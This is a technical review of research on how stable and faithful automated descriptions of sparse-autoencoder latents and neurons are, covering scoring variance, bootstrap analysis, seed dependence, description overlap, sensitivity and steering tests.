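|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 | 0.12 / 0.11 |
| Sample | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 | −0.01 / −0.08 |
| Explainer | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 | 0.48 / 0.29 |
| Wording | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 | 0.65 / 0.85 |

Paraphrasing a description changes the results little, except for fuzzing. Almost none of the differences between features persist when new excerpts are drawn from the same corpus, even though this should matter as little as paraphrasing.

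Gemini Flash described one Pythia-160M feature as academic or technical writing in all five draws, but the simulation score ranged from −0.32 to 0.71. For another feature, three of the five descriptions are worded identically in the paper ("Algebraic equations, variable assignments, and mathematical expressions."), but their simulation scores were 0.25, 0.73 and −0.01. The descriptions can't explain that difference, so van der Ben and colleagues attribute it to the excerpts used in the test.

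The tests were also small. Detection used ten excerpts that activate the feature and ten that don't, so one answer changes the score by 0.05. Within each draw, the standard deviation of the detection scores was about 0.05 or 0.06, or roughly one excerpt. Even if every description were equally accurate, chance would produce at least that much spread with 20 excerpts. Simulation may have the same problem. The paper defines it as predicting an activation for every token, but its printed prompt calls for one number per text. With 20 texts and a true correlation of 0.2, the measured correlation would have a standard deviation of 0.22 from chance. Paulo and colleagues tested each description on 200 excerpts, which would cut the error from chance by about two thirds. The low ICCs are therefore strong evidence against judging a single feature by a test of this size, but weaker evidence against detection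 or simulation in general.

The fuzzing result needs a similar qualification. The average fuzzing score in this study was between 0.51 and 0.57 (guessing gives 0.5), while Paulo and colleagues found a median of about 0.75. A test with scores this close to chance can't rank descriptions reliably, so the problem may be this study's version of fuzzing.

Researchers often use scores to choose which features to study, and unstable scores can greatly change that choice. About seven of the ten Pythia-160M features with the highest simulation scores stayed in the top ten when only the wording changed. When the sample changed, two top-ten lists shared fewer than 0.5 features on average, about as many as random selection would give.

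Some of the change affects all features at once. The average simulation score on Pythia-160M was 0.21, 0.27, 0.52, 0.08 and −0.12 in the five draws, and the averages on Apertus-8B followed almost the same pattern. Judging by the published averages and standard deviations, removing this shared shift would raise the ICC for Pythia-160M from −0.02 to only about 0.12, so the shift isn't the main reason the ICC is low. It also can't change which features score highest.

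Drawing a new sample of excerpts matters for comparisons between kinds of autoencoder. On Pythia-160M, the largest difference in average simulation score between three designs was 0.15, while a new sample could change the average by 0.65. Van der Ben and colleagues conclude that the choice of procedure accounts for more variation than the choice of design, on every score and in both models. Two designs tested on the same excerpts may still be comparable, since the shift would probably affect both, but it is much harder to compare results from two papers that each drew their own excerpts.

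A feature's description can change between corpora without being wrong. One feature's description was about bacteria on the Pile, diseases on Wikipedia and computer viruses on GitHub, and its simulation score stayed between 0.69 and 0.88. The feature may well respond to infection broadly, with each corpus showing one side of it. But scores were also unstable between the Pile and C4, which are too similar for this explanation to be convincing.

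Van der Ben and colleagues propose a stability check to run before interpreting scores. The researcher repeats the evaluation several times, changing one factor, preferably the sample because it takes little effort to change. An ICC below 0.5 means that the scores are unreliable. The researcher also divides the overlap between the top features of different runs by the overlap expected by chance. A ratio below 2 means that the selection is close to random.

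The check is worth running, but passing it proves little because, with 250 features, two top-ten lists that overlap at twice the chance rate still share less than one feature on average. The study used a single scorer and one layer per model, so it doesn't show how much scores depend on either choice. Its other recommendation, which is easier to follow, is that papers report the corpus, the number of excerpts and how they were chosen, the number of draws, the explainer and at least one measure of stability.

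Checking whether the descriptions stay similar would take less work, but it doesn't reveal unstable scores. The Pythia-160M descriptions had an average similarity of 0.89 across draws, on a scale where 1 means identical, even though their scores varied widely. A high similarity also doesn't show that descriptions agree. For one Apertus-8B feature, the descriptions from the four corpora were about titles, the ends of phrases, the passive voice and assembly language, yet their similarity was 0.81.

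### What one probing dataset can establish

*Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (Yan, Oikarinen and Weng, 2025) treats the choice of a description as a statistical problem. A method such as CLIP-Dissect picks the concept that scores highest on a probing dataset. Because that dataset is only a sample, another concept might score higher on the full set of inputs it was drawn from. Training a classifier carries a similar risk, except that training fits a network to human categories on a sample, while a description method fits a human category to part of a network. Yan and colleagues could therefore use existing mathematical limits on how far a classifier's results on a sample can differ from its results in general.

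Suppose the list has *M* concepts and the dataset has *n* inputs. With probability at least 1 − δ, the measured accuracy of every concept on the list is within *r* of its true accuracy, where

r = √( ln(2M/δ) / (2n) )

For *M* = 1,000 concepts and 95 percent confidence (δ = 0.05), ln(2*M*/δ) is ln 40,000, or about 10.6. With 10,000 inputs, *r* is √(10.6/20,000), or about 0.02.

The same formula applies to IoU, but *n* counts only the inputs that activate the feature, show the concept, or both. If there are 100 of these, *r* is √(10.6/200), or about 0.23, no matter how many other inputs the dataset contains. The winner's score may be up to 0.23 too high and the best concept's up to 0.23 too low, so the winner's true IoU could be as much as 0.46 below the best concept's.

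Some of this uncertainty comes from searching a long list, because one of 1,000 concepts may fit well by luck. For a single concept chosen in advance, *r* would be 0.14. Lengthening the list from 1,000 to 20,000 concepts raises *r* only from 0.23 to 0.26. The amount of data matters much more than the length of the list, but *r* falls slowly as data is added. Reducing it to 0.05 for 1,000 concepts takes about 2,100 relevant inputs.

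For AUC, the bound also depends on how common the concept is. If one input in 1,000 shows the concept, a dataset of 10,000 inputs contains only about ten examples, and *r* is 0.73. Because AUC ranges from 0 to 1, this bound is too loose to be useful.

Yan and colleagues confirmed in simulations that estimates of accuracy stabilize fastest, and that estimates of AUC become much less certain for rare concepts. They suggest using such results to choose a metric. That advice needs care, because accuracy fails the NeuronEval tests, and even a precise estimate of accuracy doesn't help in choosing between descriptions of a rare concept.

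The bound covers only sampling error. It assumes that the inputs are independent draws from one population and that the list of concepts is finite. It takes the judgments about which inputs show a concept as given, so it doesn't cover mistakes in them. An IoU can also be low even when it is estimated precisely. Real errors are usually smaller than the bound, though, because it has to hold in the worst case and doesn't account for the similarity between many concepts on a list, such as "dog" and "puppy."

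The size of the dataset affects the descriptions. Yan and colleagues ran CLIP-Dissect on ResNet-50 with datasets of 100 to 50,000 images. Depending on the size, it described one neuron as "merchandising," "slogan" or "signage," and another as "python," "sculpture" or "reptiles."

### Describing the same feature a hundred times

Few researchers can collect a hundred new probing datasets to see how often a description changes. Yan and colleagues use the bootstrap instead, a standard statistical method that imitates new datasets by resampling the one at hand:

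1. Draw as many inputs from the probing dataset as it contains, putting each one back after drawing it. Some inputs then appear several times, and about 37 percent don't appear at all.
2. Run the description method on this resample and record the concept it picks.
3. Repeat this 100 times and count how often each concept wins.
4. Collect the winners, starting with the most frequent, until they account for at least 95 runs.

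For example, if "fur" wins 60 of 100 runs, "ears" 30, "dog" 7 and "whiskers" 3, the candidate set is "fur," "ears" and "dog." Reporting only "fur" would hide how often "ears" won.

The researchers repeated the analysis with Network Dissection and CLIP-Dissect on three image networks. The table shows how often the runs produced the most frequent concept, and the average number of concepts needed to cover 90 percent of runs.

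| Network | Top concept, Network Dissection | Top concept, CLIP-Dissect | Concepts needed, Network Dissection | Concepts needed, CLIP-Dissect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 79% | 67% | 2.1 | 3.1 |
| ViT-B/16 | 91% | 51% | 1.3 | 5.9 |
| ConvNeXt-Base | 28% | 54% | 7.0 | 5.6 |

Even in the best case, the description changed in about one run in eleven. Yan and colleagues suggest that Network Dissection is more stable on ResNet-50 because it uses the location of the activations within the image. That may be right, but it can't fully explain the difference, since Network Dissection also uses location on ConvNeXt-Base, where it is the less stable method. A method's stability on one network is evidently a poor guide to its stability on another.

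Some of the disagreement between runs may be harmless. If half of the runs select "dog" and half select "puppy", they are counted as different descriptions, although either would be adequate. Getting both "dog" and "tire" would be much more informative, because it suggests that the feature is polysemantic.

The procedure takes little compute because the network has to process the images only once. For CLIP-Dissect on ConvNeXt-Base with about 1,200 concepts, 100 resamples added roughly 30 percent to the running time. With 20,000 concepts, the resamples more than doubled it.

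Yan and colleagues also guarantee that the candidate set contains the right concept if that concept is on the list and its true score exceeds every other concept's by some margin. If the margin is at least 2*r*, a single run on a fresh dataset picks the right concept with probability at least 1 − δ. With 1,000 concepts and 100 relevant inputs, an IoU margin of 0.46 is therefore enough for 95 percent confidence. Closely related concepts such as "fur" and "animal" rarely have a margin that large.

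From there the argument is simple. If the right concept is missing from a set that covers 95 of 100 runs, at least 95 runs must have picked a wrong one. That would be practically impossible if the runs were independent and each had a 5 percent chance of going wrong. (The printed formula needs correcting before use, since it gives no guarantee at all to a set that covers all 100 runs.)

But the runs aren't independent, because they all resample the same inputs. If the original dataset happens to favor "fur," most of the resamples will too. In the worst case, 100 resamples are hardly more informative than one run, and the confidence stays near 95 percent instead of approaching certainty.

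Resampling also can't add anything missing from the dataset or the list. Yan and colleagues give the example of a chest X-ray network with a neuron that seems to detect cloudy lungs but responds to the markings of a particular hospital. If every cloudy lung in the probing dataset came from that hospital, or if "hospital markings" were not on the list, all 100 runs could produce the same wrong description. Adding X-rays of cloudy lungs from other hospitals, or more descriptions to the list, could expose the mistake.

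### A new autoencoder, a new dictionary

Repeating the analysis of an existing network doesn't change its neurons and channels. CaffeNet's channel 84 responds to the same pictures whoever describes it. A sparse autoencoder's latents, however, exist only after someone trains it. Training starts from random weights set by a number called the seed, and different seeds can produce different sets of latents.

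Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders on the same activations in the same order and changed only the seed. Each latent has one direction that determines when it is active and another that it adds to the reconstruction. For each of these two types of direction, the researchers paired the latents of two autoencoders so that the average cosine similarity of the pairs was as high as possible. Cosine similarity is 1 if two directions are the same and 0 if they are perpendicular. They counted a latent as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

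By this rule, two autoencoders for one layer of Pythia-160M, each with 32,768 latents, shared 42 percent of their latents. Two for Llama 3 8B, each with about 131,000 latents, shared 30 percent. Even among nine autoencoders trained on Pythia-160M, about 35 percent of an autoencoder's latents appeared in none of the other eight.

Latents without a good match in another dictionary can still be interpretable. One responds to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description has a detection score of 0.87. The latent assigned to it in the other dictionary has a similarity of only 0.10 and responds to something unrelated. Latents found with more seeds had better descriptions on average, but many found with only one seed also scored well. A good score therefore doesn't show that another training run would find the same feature, and a single run misses many features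 that people could understand.

Larger dictionaries are less consistent across training seeds. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026), dictionaries trained with different seeds matched on 92 percent of latents when each had 512 latents, 87 percent when each had 4,096, and 55 percent when each had 32,768. A small dictionary has room only for the most prominent patterns, but a large one can divide them up in many ways.

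Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, an opinion paper with experiments, argue that this picture is too pessimistic. They trained autoencoders with 16,384 latents on Pythia-160M. The TopK autoencoder, which keeps only the *k* most active latents on each input and sets the rest to zero, gave an average similarity of 0.80 between partners. This average isn't directly comparable with the 42 percent, which is a share above a cutoff. Song and colleagues also used a smaller dictionary and chose the training settings that gave the most consistent results. Still, about 83 percent of their pairs had a similarity above 0.58, so careful training probably helps.

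Their experiments with artificial data suggest why two good dictionaries may differ. When they generated data from 80 known features and trained autoencoders with 160 latents, the latents recovered the known features almost perfectly, with a similarity of 0.95, but the similarity between runs was only 0.77. With twice as many latents as necessary, several can fit the same true feature, and each run ends up with a different selection. A feature that doesn't recur in another run therefore isn't necessarily wrong.

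Common features also recur more reliably than rare ones. In the Pythia-160M experiments, the rarest latents averaged a similarity of 0.51 to their partners, and the most frequent averaged 0.96. Features for rare but important behaviors may therefore be harder to find consistently.

### Does it matter which features disappear?

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 to estimate how likely each latent is to reappear in another autoencoder. They called a latent stable if at least 95 percent of the other autoencoders had a similar one, and unstable if at most 5 percent did. About 52 percent of latents were stable and 10 percent were unstable. Longer training reduced the unstable share, but only to about 8 percent.

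Removing a random group of unstable latents harmed the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions much less than removing stable ones, even though the researchers removed four times as many unstable latents to make up for their lower activity. Unstable latents also tended to respond to superficial patterns. The word "substring" appeared in 39 percent of their descriptions, compared with 11 percent for stable latents.

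Together, the unstable latents of different runs covered nearly the same part of the activation space. Similarly, two maps can cover the same town with grids set at different angles, so that a square on one has no exact counterpart on the other. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this effect with artificial data in which 20 features lay in a single plane. Autoencoders found the plane, but individual latents reappeared only about a quarter of the time. They acknowledge that this doesn't prove that all unstable latents in GPT-2 arise in the same way.

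In a control experiment on a GPT-2 with random weights, which has learned nothing, descriptions of the SAE latents could still get high detection scores, but most of the stable latents disappeared. Training with several seeds can therefore reveal meaningless features whose descriptions score well.

*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) has since reported a serious exception to the conclusion that unstable features matter little. It examines five models in which one direction dominates the activations. The 50 most important latents reappeared with another seed only 5 to 11 percent of the time, compared with 47 to 63 percent for the whole dictionary, because each autoencoder covered the dominant direction with a different set of latents. The findings may be compatible, since Gerasimov and colleagues removed random groups, in which a few dozen exceptional latents would be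 a small minority. But an explanation is likely to list those latents in particular.

### Making the dictionary repeatable

The researchers remedied this in those five models by removing the dominant direction before training. The 50 most important latents then reappeared 73 to 99.5 percent of the time.

The type of autoencoder also affects the result. The table shows Gerasimov and colleagues' results for GPT-2 autoencoders with a similar number of latents active at a time. The original type limits activity with a penalty. Hierarchical TopK trains with several values of *k* at once, and JumpReLU learns a separate activation threshold for each latent.

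| Type | Active latents | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty | 62 | 83% | 81% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89% | 52% | 10% |
| Hierarchical TopK | 64 | 88% | 72% | 3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88% | 62% | 3% |

The original type is the most repeatable but gives the least accurate reconstruction. Paulo and Belrose also found it more repeatable than TopK. Song and colleagues found TopK more repeatable, partly because many latents in their version of the original type were almost never active, which lowered its average similarity. These studies used different measures and training settings, so no type is clearly best.

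Stability also depends on the value of *k*. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that about 64 percent of latents were stable with *k* at 64, 56 percent at 128, and almost none at 256. It also reports that six statistics from a single training run could predict which latents would be stable, with an AUC of 0.87, so a researcher who can't do several runs can still flag latents that may be unstable.

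Researchers can pool the results of several runs. Gerasimov and colleagues collected the latents from multiple autoencoders, removed near-duplicates, and built a new dictionary from those most likely to reappear. After brief further training, this dictionary reconstructed GPT-2's activations almost as well as an ordinary one. Some latents drifted toward less repeatable directions during that training, which suggests that those directions carry useful information.

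Another proposal, the archetypal autoencoder, ties the dictionary's directions to examples in the data. *Ablating Archetypes*, a 2026 paper, disputes this design's advantage, calling its stability an artifact of how training starts and how researchers measure similarity. Barez and colleagues recommend reporting stability across seeds along with reconstruction error when evaluating any autoencoder.

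If a latent has a close counterpart in a new dictionary, its description may also fit the counterpart. Song and colleagues had a language model describe both latents in each pair and a language model rate how similar the descriptions were in meaning, from 1 to 10. The ratings averaged 8.3 for the most similar pairs and 1.7 for the least similar. Each average comes from only 20 pairs, and the ratings may overstate the agreement if the two models write alike.

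Similar directions also don't guarantee similar effects. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) recommends removing each latent and its counterpart in turn and comparing how the network's output changes. In DINOv2, an image network, the share of pairs that passed this test rose from layer 6 to layer 11. It is still unknown whether a latent that passes would receive the same description in the other dictionary. The paper suggests using more detailed annotations of object parts and textures to find out.

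## Does a well-rated description show what the feature does?

Even when a description scores well on a large test and the score holds up when someone repeats the test, people who read the description in an explanation will assume several things that were not tested: that it picks out this feature and not a hundred others, that the network learned the concept, that the feature is active whenever the concept is present, and that the feature affects the output. Each of these assumptions can be false even when the score is high.

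### A hundred and one features for plural nouns

*Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (McCann, 2026) counts how often features share a description. It uses 722 SAE latents from two language models, Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 70M, which experts had described by hand for an earlier project. The latents have only 235 distinct descriptions. "Plural nouns" appears 101 times, and 82 percent of the latents share their description with at least one other.

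McCann measures the loss with mutual information, which here is the number of bits (answers to yes-or-no questions) that a description provides about which feature it belongs to:

I = log₂ N − Σ (nₐ/N) · log₂ nₐ

N is the number of features, nₐ is the number with description *a*, and the sum runs over the distinct descriptions. Suppose four features have the descriptions "fur," "fur," "ears" and "tires." Identifying one of the four takes log₂ 4 = 2 bits. Repeating "fur" loses 2/4 × log₂ 2 = 0.5 bits, which leaves 1.5. For the 722 latents, the maximum is 9.5 bits, and the descriptions provide 6.65, or 70 percent. After reading a description, a reader is on average as uncertain as someone choosing among seven equally likely latents. The description "plural nouns" accounts for about a third of the missing information.

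The latents in this collection probably overlap more than a random selection from a dictionary would, because nearly all of the most common descriptions concern singular and plural nouns and verbs. The descriptions provide 81 percent of the maximum for Pythia and 62 percent for Gemma. McCann attributes the difference largely to the collection having more Gemma latents for closely related concepts.

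It is sometimes fine for latents to share a description. The 101 latents come from 18 combinations of layer and component across two networks. Nobody would mistake a latent in Gemma for one in Pythia, and an explanation can easily give the layer. Since a network passes information from one layer to the next, several layers could each have a latent for plural nouns, and the same description could be right for all of them. McCann accepts that such repetition may be harmless, and may even show how the network is organized.

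But differences in layer can't explain all of the repetition. With 101 latents in 18 places, at least one place must have six or more. Ten latents share the description "she," and all ten are in the same place. Either their descriptions leave something out or the dictionary contains near-duplicates.

The experts' notes show that some descriptions are incomplete. Notes on the "plural nouns" latents include "scientific contexts," "multiple languages" and a remark that the latent predicts "are" and "were." Adding the notes to the descriptions would remove some of the overlap without changing any feature.

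### Telling a feature from its neighbors

Detection scoring can't reveal the problem, because it tests each feature separately, usually against random text. "Plural nouns" could score 0.95 for all 101 latents. McCann proposes a discrimination score that compares a feature *f* with the *k* features whose activating texts overlap most with its own. For each neighbor *g*, the test uses pairs of texts. One text in the pair, t⁺, activates *f* but not *g*, and the other, t⁻, activates *g* but not *f*. A language model reads the description of *f* and estimates how likely each text is to activate it. The score is

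D(f) = (1/k) · Σ P(estimate for t⁺ > estimate for t⁻)

where P is the share of pairs that meet the condition and the sum runs over the neighbors. If *f* responds to plural nouns in algebra and *g* to plural nouns in chemistry, the description "plural nouns" fits both texts and scores about 0.5, the same as guessing. "Plural nouns in algebra" should score close to 1.

McCann suggests eight neighbors and four pairs for each, or 64 estimates per feature. The proposal is sensible, but McCann hasn't run the test, so nobody knows how existing descriptions would do. The test also needs a rule for nested features, because no t⁺ exists if *f* is active only on texts that also activate *g*.

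Another correction from McCann takes less work. It divides the detection score by the number of features that share the description, so a score of 0.95 for "plural nouns" would fall to 0.009. This penalizes descriptions that correctly fit features in several layers, and an explainer could avoid the penalty by adding empty words, such as "and related terms."

Machine-written descriptions already contain many such words. McCann expects them to overlap at least as much as the experts' descriptions, but didn't measure this. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) looked through public descriptions of SAE latents in all 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B. More than 150 mention coffee, but only three have identical wording ("references to coffee"). Exact repetition may therefore be less common in machine-written descriptions than McCann expects.

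Different wording doesn't necessarily help the reader, though. Layer 18 alone has five coffee latents, with descriptions such as "references to cafés and coffee culture" and "references to coffee and its cultural significance." For each description, Ronge and colleagues chose ten words or phrases that fit it particularly well and measured how strongly all five latents responded. If the differences in wording were informative, each latent should have responded more strongly to its own list than the other four did, but this was true of only two latents.

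The test was unfair for at least one latent, described as "references to drinks, particularly wine and coffee." This latent responds mainly after phrases such as "cup of" or "drank," so isolated words barely activate it. But it also responds to "cup of poison," which the description wouldn't lead a reader to expect.

Two latents can also have different descriptions but nearly the same effect on the output. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) describes a pair in Pythia-160M, one active on "the" and the other on possessives such as "whose." They were active 316 and 57 times, but only 7 times together. Zhang and Wang then added each latent's direction to the network's activations at positions where neither latent was naturally active. Both directions made the word "aim" more likely by similar amounts, and their effects on the whole output had a cosine similarity of 0.94.

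Zhang and Wang call this feature sharding. The two latents need different descriptions of what activates them, but the same description of their effect could be correct for both. An explanation that mentioned only "the" would suggest that the effect is specific to that word, although possessives produce much the same effect in the network.

Near-duplicates are especially common among the latents that contribute most to the total activation. In the median autoencoder that Zhang and Wang examined, the top quarter of latents by this measure had 1.64 times the average number of partners with a similar direction. Their descriptions were also slightly less accurate. Using only the description, a language model put three texts in the right order of activation 61.8 percent of the time for these latents and 64.1 percent for the rest, compared with 16.7 percent for guessing. These latents matter because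 an explanation that lists the most active features will draw on them more than on any other quarter.

### Good scores from partly random autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder's encoder weights determine when its latents are active, and its decoder weights set the directions those latents add to the reconstruction. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders in which either the encoder or the decoder kept its random starting values. They also trained a version with a "soft-frozen" decoder, whose directions could change during training but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting values.

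GPT-4o mini then described 200 latents from each version and took a detection test with 50 activating and 50 random excerpts per latent. The fully trained autoencoder averaged 0.90, and the soft-frozen version averaged 0.87 or 0.88 (the paper gives both figures). The table shows three other measures for the same type of autoencoder on Gemma 2 2B. "Classification" is the accuracy of the best single latent at recognizing a concept such as a profession or a language. "Editing" measures whether changing the latents can alter one fact about a subject, such as the country Paris is in, without altering others.

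| Version | Variance explained | Classification | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Random decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Random encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The soft-frozen version, which scored 0.87 against 0.90 for learned features, has a fully trained encoder. It therefore learned when each latent should be active, which is all a detection test measures, so its score doesn't show that random features get descriptions almost as good as learned ones. When the encoder was random, making the activation patterns random too, the descriptions were much worse, and only about 30 percent of the latents scored above 0.7.

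A similarity of 0.8 also leaves more freedom than it may seem to. A direction at that limit can be written as

d = 0.8·r + 0.6·u

where r is the random starting direction and u is any direction perpendicular to it. Training can point u at a concept, which gives d a similarity of about 0.6 with that concept. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304-dimensional activation space typically have a similarity of about 0.02. The soft-frozen latents could therefore have learned a good deal. When Korznikov and colleagues raised the limit to 0.95, the variance explained fell to 0.69 and the editing score to 0.68, but their table of stricter limits has no description scores.

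The experiment does show that a good description score isn't enough to conclude that the autoencoder has found the network's own units. The score doesn't depend on the decoder directions, so it can't show that they are right. Good reconstruction can't show this either. In another experiment, the researchers generated artificial activations from 3,200 known features, most of them rare, and trained four types of autoencoder on them. All four explained about 71 percent of the variance, but three recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the features and the best recovered 43 percent.

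Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of current evaluations rather than a verdict against sparse autoencoders. In their own tests, over three runs, fully trained autoencoders did significantly better than partly random ones in 21 of 30 comparisons for classification and 20 of 30 for editing. The description scores, however, come from a single run.

Lamsiyah and colleagues report that Heap and colleagues randomized the analyzed network instead of the autoencoder and, in several settings, got description scores similar to those for trained networks. An untrained network still responds differently to different words, so a latent could be active on every "Tuesday" and get an accurate description. That description would reflect the text, not anything the network had learned. Repeating the training with several seeds, as in the GPT-2 experiments, can help expose such latents.

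### Silent where the description fits

If a latent activates only on harmful requests, people may assume that it activates on harmful requests in general, even though they have seen none of the requests that don't activate it.

Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, measured how often this assumption fails. For each latent, they gave GPT-4.1 mini 15 activating excerpts and had it write ten new texts of the same kind. The latent's sensitivity is the share of the new texts that activate it. They left out the description because, if a latent failed to activate on texts written from one, either the description or the latent could be at fault, and they wanted to measure the latent.

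Most latents did well. But among 1,347 latents from a large Gemma dictionary whose descriptions scored at least 0.9, 82 responded to five or fewer of the ten new texts, and 23 of those responded to two or fewer. With so few texts, some of the 82 may have scored low by chance. A latent with a true sensitivity of 70 percent would respond to five or fewer about 15 percent of the time. It would respond to two or fewer less than 0.2 percent of the time, so chance can't explain most of the 23.

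Poor imitation explains very little of the new texts' failure to activate the latents. Human raters compared 62 texts that had failed to activate a latent with excerpts that had activated it, without knowing which kind of text they were judging. They rated 79 percent of the failed texts "indistinguishable" from the excerpts, compared with 83 percent of real activating excerpts.

The description "harmful requests" would have low precision for such a latent. It could still get a high detection score, because the random excerpts in the test would rarely include a harmful request that doesn't activate the latent.

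One known cause is feature absorption. If a dictionary has a latent for mathematics and another for algebra, an algebra text could activate both. Training rewards sparsity, so the mathematics latent may end up inactive whenever the algebra latent is active. The description "mathematics" then fits the general latent well except on algebra texts. Larger dictionaries have more specific latents, and Tian and colleagues found that average sensitivity fell from 0.92–0.94 with 65,000 latents to 0.85–0.87 with a million.

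The network may therefore have registered the concept even when one latent doesn't activate. Another latent may have activated instead, and a group of latents might cover the concept reliably even if none of them does so alone. Still, a reader can't infer much from a feature's absence from an explanation. These averages probably also overstate how reliable latents are in general, because the study left out rare latents and those that need a longer context. In the million-latent dictionaries, this excluded 79 percent of the latents sampled.

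### Active without being influential

A description of when a feature is active doesn't explain what the feature contributes. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* assesses the two separately, applying an observational test and an intervention test to GPT-4's descriptions of neurons in GPT-2 XL.

For the observational test, the researchers took 300 neurons whose descriptions had simulation scores of at least 0.8. GPT-3.5 wrote sentences containing words that fit each description, and judged whether words that activated the neuron in a large corpus fit the description. On average, the neurons stayed inactive on about a third of the words that fit (precision 0.64), and about half of the words that activated them didn't fit (recall 0.50). GPT-4 described one neuron as responding to days of the week, but the neuron was active on "Wednesday" in one sentence, inactive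 on "Thursday" in another, and active in a sentence about Philadelphia.

The test is strict because it counts any activation above zero, whereas GPT-4 based its descriptions on the strongest activations. A neuron that responds strongly to weekdays and faintly to many other words would have low recall. Some descriptions are also too vague to test fairly. More than 30 percent of GPT-4's descriptions contain the phrase "related to," and it is unclear whether, for example, "pizza and related food items" includes mozzarella.

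The intervention test replaces a neuron's activation on one input with its activation on another. For example, the researchers could run the network on "The year after 2023 is" but give a neuron its activation from "The year after 2000 is". If that neuron carries the year, the network should answer 2001. They ran such tests on groups of neurons whose descriptions were about numbers, verbs, times or places, using tasks such as completing a sentence in the past tense or naming a country's capital.

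Within each group of tasks, the researchers ranked the neurons by how confidently GPT-4's descriptions assigned them the concept, then swapped a growing share of them. On most tasks, choosing neurons this way worked about as well as choosing them at random. Only the descriptions about numbers did better than random. The researchers found no task in which swapping a single neuron changed the network's answer as predicted.

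The researchers also ranked neurons by how selectively each was active on the relevant words, without using the descriptions. Swapping these neurons had far larger effects. In the first layer, the top 20 percent accounted for 80 percent of the effect. So activations helped predict influence when the researchers measured them directly on the relevant words. At least part of the failure must therefore come from inaccurate descriptions and not from a general gap between activity and influence. The neurons in this 2023 study are more likely to be polysemantic than SAE latents, so the result may not carry over to latents.

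An intervention can mislead whether or not it changes the output. If several neurons carry the same information, changing one may have no effect even though the network normally uses it. An intervention can also change the output through a route that the network doesn't normally use. Lamsiyah and colleagues recount such a case from Makelov and colleagues. The edited direction combined a part that varied with the concept but had no connection to the output with a part that could affect the output but was normally inactive. Editing along this direction passed the signal from the first part to the second, which changed the answer.

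Editing an SAE latent adds a further complication. If researchers replace a layer's activations with the autoencoder's edited reconstruction, they also remove everything the autoencoder had failed to reconstruct, and that loss may change the output. The remedy is to keep the original activations and add only the change:

x′ = x + (f′ᵢ − fᵢ)·dᵢ

Here fᵢ is the latent's original activation, f′ᵢ is the new one and dᵢ is its direction. Even this test shows only what the edit does. To support a claim about how the network normally works, Lamsiyah and colleagues also want inputs that differ only in the concept, and tests of other routes to the same output. The 2019 CaffeNet study deleted a class's frequent channels, which showed that the channels matter to the class but did not test their descriptions.

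### Describing and testing the effect

Some descriptions state a feature's effect directly, such as the output descriptions that the agent DAFI writes. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite Gur-Arieh and colleagues (2025) for the distinction between these output-centered descriptions and descriptions of what activates a feature. A detection score can't show whether an output-centered description is right, so that kind of description needs a separate test.

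The usual test is to steer the network by adding a latent's direction to its activations, then check whether the output moves toward the concept. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, trained 90 autoencoders on three language models. For each autoencoder, they averaged the description scores of 1,000 latents and steered with 100 of those latents, chosen at random. A language model gave the resulting text three ratings from 0 to 2, for how well it showed the concept, followed the instructions and read fluently. The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so it is zero if any of them is zero.

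Autoencoders with better description scores had only a slight tendency to steer better. Kendall's tau was 0.30, so the two scores put about 65 percent of the pairs of autoencoders in the same order, compared with 50 percent by chance. The comparison is between whole autoencoders, so it doesn't show whether better-described latents within one autoencoder steer better. Steering was weak overall, with average scores of 0.13 to 0.17 out of 2.

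Wang and colleagues got better results by amplifying each latent, measuring how much this changed the network's confidence in its most likely next words, and steering with the latents that changed it most. The average scores rose to between 0.29 and 0.40. The gain is probably somewhat inflated, because they tried several groups of latents for each autoencoder and kept the group that steered best.

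The gain was almost unrelated to the description score, with a tau of −0.07. Wang and colleagues conclude that for the most effective latents, interpretability may be irrelevant or even harmful. But the gain is a percentage of each autoencoder's starting score, so a lower starting score makes a large gain easier. The result doesn't show that latents with better descriptions steer worse.

Ronge and colleagues checked that the basic method works on Llama 3.1 8B, then examined steering in individual cases. A latent in layer 18, described as "mentions of coffee and related terms," was active on English, German and Japanese text about coffee. When they amplified it, the network completed "My favorite drink is" with coffee instead of a margarita. Suppressing it removed coffee from a sentence about Swedish breakfasts. Latents for sadness and hypothetical statements also behaved as described.

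Other latents were less predictable. Amplifying one for tennis changed the sport the network named as its favorite from baseball to soccer, and the network named tennis only when the researchers doubled the strength. Amplifying a latent for coffee's effects on health made the network mention coffee at a strength of 5 and tea at 6. Amplifying one described as "pigeons and airborne topics" changed the network's example of a bird from a hummingbird to an American robin. The three latents described as "references to coffee," each in a different layer, responded to different words and had different effects on the output.

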